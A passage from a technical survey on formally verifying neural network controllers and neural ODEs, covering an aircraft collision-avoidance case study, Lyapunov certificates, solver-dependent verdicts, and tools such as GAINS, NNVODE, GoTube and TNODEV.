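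Queries like this one are polynomial and can have a complicated logical structure, while most verifiers are built for linear conditions in a simple form. A second algorithm, Mosaic, splits the query into cases and replaces the polynomial conditions with linear approximations so that an existing verifier, here nnenum, can handle them. If nnenum reports a possible counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region where the network is linear and checks the original conditions there exactly. For the aircraft study below, a naive rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

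### What the aircraft study found

The main case study is about networks that generate advice for a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU nodes, and the previous advice determines which network runs. The envelope and the invariant came from an earlier proof about collision avoidance. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds away.

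| Previous advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 hours |
| Six others, to climb or descend | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

The six unsafe networks took a long time because the program listed every region of counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. It found the first one within 1.4 hours in each case. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then orders a descent at 1,500 or more. The two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

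The two safe results exclude the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for these networks too. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because linear approximations alone produced false counterexamples.

A smaller study of an airship in wind showed that tests of average performance can miss safety failures. The controller performed very well on average, but verification found it unsafe in large parts of the state space, because unlikely winds could make it fail.

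### The price of a certificate

The main drawback of all these methods is that someone has to find a certificate first. Suppose the cart uses continuous feedback with u = −x − v. It behaves like a mass on a spring with friction and comes to rest at 0. An obvious candidate is V = x² + v², but

dV/dt = 2·x·v + 2·v·(−x − v) = −2·v²

This is 0 whenever v is 0, so a verifier returns sat, with x = 1 and v = 0 as a counterexample. For V = x² + x·v + v², the same calculation gives dV/dt = −V, which proves that the cart is stable. The sat result was correct, but it showed only that the first V was a poor choice, not that the cart was unstable.

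A sat result is therefore less conclusive here than in a query about ACAS Xu. The fault may be in the controller or only in the certificate, and failing to find any certificate doesn't prove that the system is unstable or unsafe. Simulating the system from the counterexample may help, since a path that leaves the safe region shows that the system is unsafe. Similarly, an action that a control envelope forbids may be harmless, because the envelope can be stricter than necessary.

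An unsat result may also cover very few states. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, the region contains hardly any states, and the condition holds because there is almost nothing to check. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until nothing is left. To keep the region large, they add a term to the training objective, as do Shi and colleagues. It therefore helps to know how many states an unsat result covers.

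A control envelope doesn't need a trained V, but it requires expert knowledge of how to keep the plant safe. Getting that knowledge is realistic for cars and aircraft, which engineers have studied for decades, but much harder for a new kind of robot. The network also has to stay within the envelope. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is currently the shortage of network controllers that are safe for all time.

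## What if the network is itself a differential equation?

In the closed-loop problems, a network chooses the control signal and separate equations describe the plant. A *neural ordinary differential equation*, or neural ODE, puts the network inside the equation:

dx/dt = f(x), x(0) = u

The network f maps a state to its rate of change. The model's input is the starting state u, and its output is the state x(T) at a fixed time T, usually 1.

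Neural ODEs are closely related to residual networks (ResNets), a common type of image classifier. Each ResNet block adds a correction to its input, turning x into x + f(x), which is a forward Euler step of length 1. A neural ODE replaces a stack of these blocks with a differential equation, so x changes continuously.

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) describes two uses of neural ODEs. In a classifier, a neural ODE replaces several similar layers, and only the final state x(T) matters. A neural ODE can also model a physical process from data, in which case the whole path up to T matters.

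For a classifier, the query is still whether some u in X gives an x(T) in U. X can still be a box around an image, and U can contain the outputs in which a wrong class scores highest. But the function from u to x(T) is now the solution of a differential equation, and for most networks it has no formula.

Two different paths of a neural ODE never meet, because only one path passes through each state. A neural ODE with one variable therefore keeps its inputs in order, so it can't turn x into −x. *Augmented* neural ODEs add variables so the paths can pass each other without meeting.

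### One query file, several verdicts

Take the equation dx/dt = −x with starting states from 0 to 1, and the claim that x(1) is at most 0.35. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the conditions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 0.35))
```

The ONNX file determines what `Y_0` means, and ONNX has no operation that solves a differential equation. If the file contains only f, `Y_0` is the rate of change, which lies between −1 and 0. The verifier then returns unsat, but we can't infer anything about x(1) from that.

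The file can also contain a numerical solver *unrolled* into layers, with a copy of f for each time the solver evaluates it. With four Euler steps of size 0.25, each step multiplies x by 0.75, so the output is about 0.316·u and the claim holds. The exact solution is e⁻¹·u, or about 0.368·u, so the claim is false for the differential equation itself.

| What `Y_0` stands for | Largest value | Verdict |
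|---|---|---|
| The network f | 0 | unsat |
| 4 Euler steps | 0.316 | unsat |
| 10 Euler steps | 0.349 | unsat |
| 11 Euler steps | 0.3505 | sat |
| 1 fourth-order Runge–Kutta step | 0.375 | sat |
| Exact solution | 0.368 | sat |

The Runge–Kutta method in the table evaluates f four times and combines the results, so it takes about as much computation as four Euler steps. It overestimates x(1) here, so the claim "x(1) stays below 0.37" is true for the exact solution but false for this solver.

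If f is linear, so that dx/dt = A·x, the solution at time T is e^(A·T)·u. Because e^(A·T) is a matrix, the ONNX file can contain this solution as a single linear layer, exact apart from rounding. This doesn't work if f contains activation functions.

### The program or the equation?

Whether to verify the solver's steps or the exact solution depends on how the neural ODE is used. If a classifier runs four Euler steps, those steps are the deployed system, and nobody computes the exact solution. If the neural ODE describes how a vehicle moves, the steps only approximate the motion, so a proof should cover the exact solution.

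*ResNet After All* reports that if a model is trained with solver steps that are too coarse, switching to an equally or more accurate solver afterwards can sharply reduce the model's accuracy. The network apparently depends on the errors of the solver it was trained with, so for a classifier it makes sense to verify the network and the solver together.

If the solver takes fixed steps, unrolling it gives an ordinary network that a VNN-COMP tool could in principle verify. But as with linking copies of a controller, the network grows with every step, and the bounds tend to loosen.

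*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows how hard the worst case becomes as the number of steps grows. It covers neural ODEs with five variables and a piecewise linear f, solved in discrete steps. The problem is to decide whether the path enters a target region within a given number of steps. If the step limit is written in unary, as a row of that many marks, it can be no larger than the problem's description, and the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, a short file can specify an enormous number of steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, a class provably harder than NP. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every instance correctly.

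### Solvers that choose their own steps

Many neural ODEs use an *adaptive* solver, which takes short steps where the estimated error is large and longer steps elsewhere. The sequence of steps therefore depends on the input.

For dx/dt = −x, an Euler step of length h gives x − h·x, while a more accurate method gives x − h·x + h²·x/2. The difference, h²·x/2, can be used to estimate the error. Suppose a solver first tries h = 1/2, switches to 1/4 if the estimate exceeds 0.05, and uses the chosen length for every step. It accepts h = 1/2 for starting states up to 0.4. Starting at 0.4, it reaches t = 1 in two steps and ends at 0.1. Starting just above 0.4, it takes four steps and ends at about 0.127.

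The exact solution has no such jump. A verifier could handle this solver by splitting the input region at 0.4. But a real adaptive solver can choose any length for each step, so one input region can lead to infinitely many sequences of step lengths.

*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) changes the solver to make verification possible. Its *controlled* solver can only keep its step length, multiply it by a fixed whole number or divide it by that number. With a factor of 2, for example, a step of 1/4 can be followed by a step of 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2. The solver never chooses a longer step than an ordinary adaptive solver would, and with this factor it normally needs at most twice as many steps.

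The number of sequences is now finite but still grows exponentially with T. The verifier, GAINS, therefore merges sequences that reach the same time with the same step length, and keeps bounds that cover all of them. This makes the number of solver steps to analyse grow only slightly faster than T². Where two sequences give different linear upper bounds, GAINS writes their maximum with a ReLU, as MathWorks did for the ACAS Xu scores, and then applies the usual straight-line bounds.

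The table shows their results on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with each pixel changed by up to 0.1. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training method | Correct, unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proved correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| With GAINS | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

GAINS couldn't prove any image robust for the network trained on adversarial examples, although the attack failed on 95.4 per cent of them. So the method is useful mainly for networks trained with it. On a harder set of clothing images, training with GAINS lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6 to 75.1 per cent, and GAINS proved 62.5 per cent of the images robust.

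Training with GAINS reduced accuracy much less when the task was predicting medical measurements 24 hours ahead. The average error rose by less than 1 per cent. For changes of up to 0.05 in the rescaled inputs, the share of predictions with a proved limit on the error rose from 0 to 96.2 per cent.

Zeqiri and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change the solver's steps by altering the input image. With alterations of up to 0.1, the attack succeeded on about 99 per cent of the digit images for the network with standard training, and on 65 to 73 per cent for networks trained with GAINS. An analysis that ignores the solver can therefore miss changes in its steps that an attacker can cause on most images.

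Adaptive solvers also make testing less reliable. Zeqiri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Huang and others, who found that neural ODEs looked robust mainly because weak attacks failed on them. The solver probably made the gradients used in those attacks misleading.

### Enclosing the exact solution

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had earlier verified the differential equation and left out the solver. Their tool, NNVODE, was the first to give deterministic guarantees for models that combine neural ODEs with standard layers. It passes star sets through the standard layers and linear ODE blocks, and uses CORA's zonotopes for non-linear blocks.

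The NNVODE evaluation used six digit classifiers and 50 images for each type of change. With changes of up to 0.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, NNVODE proved robustness for 98 to 100 per cent of the images. The time per image ranged from about a tenth of a second to 18 minutes, depending on the model. Every ODE block was linear and so equivalent to an ordinary linear layer, which makes these results less impressive than they look.

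Non-linear blocks are much harder to verify. Adding extra variables, known as augmentation, can make a neural ODE more expressive but also much slower to verify. On a model of a damped oscillator, the fastest method took 34 seconds with no extra variables, 146 with one and 441 with two. The other three methods all exceeded the two-hour limit with two extra variables.

The team also replaced the car's equations in ARCH-COMP's cruise control problem with neural ODEs trained on simulation data. NNVODE proved all three versions safe, taking 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 999 seconds with a non-linear one. As with the drone in LSNC-ReLU, the proofs for the neural ODEs don't cover the original equations without a bound on the neural ODEs' error.

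NNVODE's method for non-linear blocks assumes smooth activation functions. With ReLUs, f is linear within each pattern of active and inactive nodes, so the neural ODE is a hybrid system that switches between linear equations. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use this to verify other non-linear systems. They train a ReLU neural ODE to imitate the original system, prove a bound on the error, and add a disturbance of up to that size to the neural ODE. If SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid systems, proves that the neural ODE is safe with this disturbance, the original system is safe too.

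### Guarantees with a confidence level

A deterministic method returns a set that must contain every path if its calculations are correct, while a statistical method returns a set that contains every path with a stated probability.

Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, introduced a statistical method called Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability. It starts from a ball of possible inputs and encloses the states at each chosen time as follows:

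1. Compute the path from the centre of the ball.
2. Pick random points on the surface of the ball and follow their paths to the chosen time.
3. Use gradient descent to find starting points whose paths end further from the central path.
4. Around each point already tried, calculate a region in which no path can end much further away, and skip that region in later searches.
5. Stop when the search has covered enough of the surface for the required confidence, and draw an ellipsoid around the central path that reaches the largest distance found.

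Tracking the ball's surface is enough because paths never cross, so points that start inside the ball stay inside its moving surface. For dx/dt = −x, the starting interval from 0 to 1 has its centre at 0.5, and its surface is the two end points. At time 1, the centre is at 0.184 and both end points are 0.184 away from it, which gives the correct range of 0 to 0.368.

For each time, the method goes back to the original ball, so it avoids the wrapping effect. The required number of samples is at most proportional to

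ln(1/γ)·(δ/r)²ⁿ

where 1 − γ is the confidence, δ the radius of the starting ball, r a lower limit on the size of the skipped regions and n the number of variables. Confidence is cheap, since going from 95 to 99.99 per cent only triples the bound. Extra variables are expensive. If δ/r is 2, the second factor is about 1,000 for five variables and 10³⁰ for fifty. Gruenbacher and colleagues say that their approach scales to large neural ODEs, but this formula gives little support for that, and Zeqiri and colleagues consider the method intractable for their own larger models.

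The 95 per cent here means something different from the probability in NNV's conformal mode, which allows a small share of inputs to fall outside the set. With Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability, the whole set should be right in at least 95 per cent of runs, but the user can't tell whether the set from a particular run is wrong.

GoTube (2022) extended the method to longer time horizons. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), GoTube also estimates from samples how quickly paths can spread apart, so it can handle systems whose equations are unknown. *TubeDAgger* uses GoTube to enclose the states that an expert controller visits. The aim is for the expert to intervene less often while another controller learns.

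A statistical guarantee is weaker, but it was not faster to obtain in tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. The table gives times in seconds for three non-linear neural ODEs.

| Model | Time horizon | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 10 | 107 | 42 | 46 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | 140 | 28 | 7.5 |
| Cart and pole | 2 | 3,066 | 36 | 835 |

GoTube also returned the largest sets in most cases. But NNVODE's developers ran these tests, tried only three to five settings per problem, and acknowledge they are not experts in the other tools.

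### Fast boxes and repeated splitting

The newest tools use simpler sets to save time. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, use an interval embedding like the one in immrax. On a spiral with two variables, this took 0.66 seconds, compared with 19.6 for CORA and 17.3 for NNV 2.0, the 2023 version of NNV that includes NNVODE. But its enclosure was about 15 times as large as CORA's. Following only the boundary of the starting set halved the enclosure's size and took 2.8 seconds.

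Until 2026, tools for neural ODEs computed one enclosure and stopped if it was too large. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) added counterexample search and input splitting, which are standard for ordinary networks. Its verifier encloses the outputs in the same kind of box.

TNODEV proved all six test problems, which had 2 to 12 variables. The choice of which input to split mattered a lot. On a cart and pole model with 12 variables, always splitting the widest input required 1,019 pieces. Splitting the input with the highest product of width and largest possible effect on the rates of change required 32 and cut the time from 164 seconds to 56. A more elaborate rule, which recalculated the enclosure once for every input before each split, failed on four of the six problems.

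On digit classifiers, TNODEV was faster but proved less. The next table covers 50 images with changes of up to 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. Neither tool split the inputs, and TNODEV used NNV 2.0 for the ordinary layers.

| Classifier | Tool | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.8 |
| Smaller | TNODEV | 29 | 2.2 |
| Larger | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166 |
| Larger | TNODEV | 30 | 0.83 |

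The ODE blocks are linear, so star sets can represent their outputs exactly, while TNODEV's boxes become seven or eight times too wide. Splitting the input box into smaller ones could help, but an image has so many inputs that a different kind of set seems more promising.

Sayed and colleagues describe TNODEV as sound, but it solves the equations for its bounds numerically, and the method as they describe it adds no margin for the solver's error. In our example, the upper bound starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = −x. If the solver took four Euler steps, the bound would end at 0.316, and the tool would wrongly verify that x(1) is at most 0.35. An accurate solver makes such a mistake unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Taylor models avoid this problem because they include a bound on the error.

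The reported speeds also need some caution. TNODEV's developers report that it computes an enclosure for the spiral 83 times as fast as CORA, but its method starts from a rough enclosure of all the paths, which they obtain from CORA. The figure therefore probably leaves out the time for that first step, or the first step uses a much coarser CORA run than the one in the comparison.

### From a residual network to its differential equation

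It is also possible to verify a ResNet and transfer the result to the matching neural ODE, if we know how far apart their outputs can be. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, derive a limit for a ResNet with one block. By Taylor's theorem,

x(1) = u + f(u) + ½·f′(x\*)·f(x\*)

where f′ is the derivative of f and x\* is an unknown state on the path. The first two terms are the ResNet's output and the last is the error. With several variables, x\* can differ between the components of the state, so the method bounds the error term over every state that the neural ODE can pass through.

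For dx/dt = −x, the ResNet's output is u − u = 0 and the error is x\*/2. Since x\* lies between 0 and 1, the neural ODE's output lies between 0 and 0.5. This range is correct but too loose to settle the claim about 0.35.

Applying the same formula to four steps of 0.25 works much better. The error in each step is x\*/32, where x\* lies between the values at the end and the start of the step. Each step therefore multiplies x by a number between 0.774 and 0.781, and a path that starts at 1 ends between 0.359 and 0.373. This proves that the exact solution exceeds the limit of 0.35, even though the four Euler steps alone stay within it.

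Sayed and colleagues tested their one-step bound on the fixed-point attractor, a neural ODE with five variables. It limited the error to at most 0.064 in any variable, compared with 0.64 for an earlier bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022). With the new bound, they could use the ResNet's outputs to prove that the neural ODE was safe, and vice versa. The earlier bound was too loose for either proof.

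The practical benefit is less clear when the neural ODE is the model to verify. To bound the error, the method first has to enclose all states of the neural ODE from time 0 to 1. That enclosure already includes the final states, so a tool could check them directly. The result is more useful for verifying the ResNet, or for showing how closely the two models agree.

It also covers only one block. A deep ResNet has different weights in each block, and Sander and colleagues show that it need not approach a neural ODE as the number of blocks grows. It does so only if the blocks change smoothly from one to the next.

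### Neural ODEs in the competitions

No neural ODEs appear in the published 2026 benchmark descriptions for VNN-COMP or ARCH-COMP. The VNN-COMP benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contain ordinary networks, and the networks in the ARCH-COMP category are controllers for plants with known equations. NNV takes part in VNN-COMP and can analyse neural ODEs, but these benchmarks don't test that ability.

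Researchers have proposed suitable problems. The fixed-point attractor comes from Musau and Johnson's 2018 benchmark proposal for the ARCH workshop. It is a continuous-time recurrent network, an older model whose nodes continuously influence each other, and has since become a common test for neural ODE tools. In *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayed (2026) plans a more practical test, in which a neural ODE on an underwater vehicle distinguishes plankton from bubbles in camera images.

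VNN-COMP could include neural ODEs solved with fixed steps today, since their unrolled solvers fit in an ONNX file. A benchmark for the exact solution would need a format that marks f as a rate of change and specifies the time T. A benchmark for an adaptive solver would also have to specify the method, the error tolerance and the rule for changing the step length, because the same network can satisfy a property under one solver and violate it under another.
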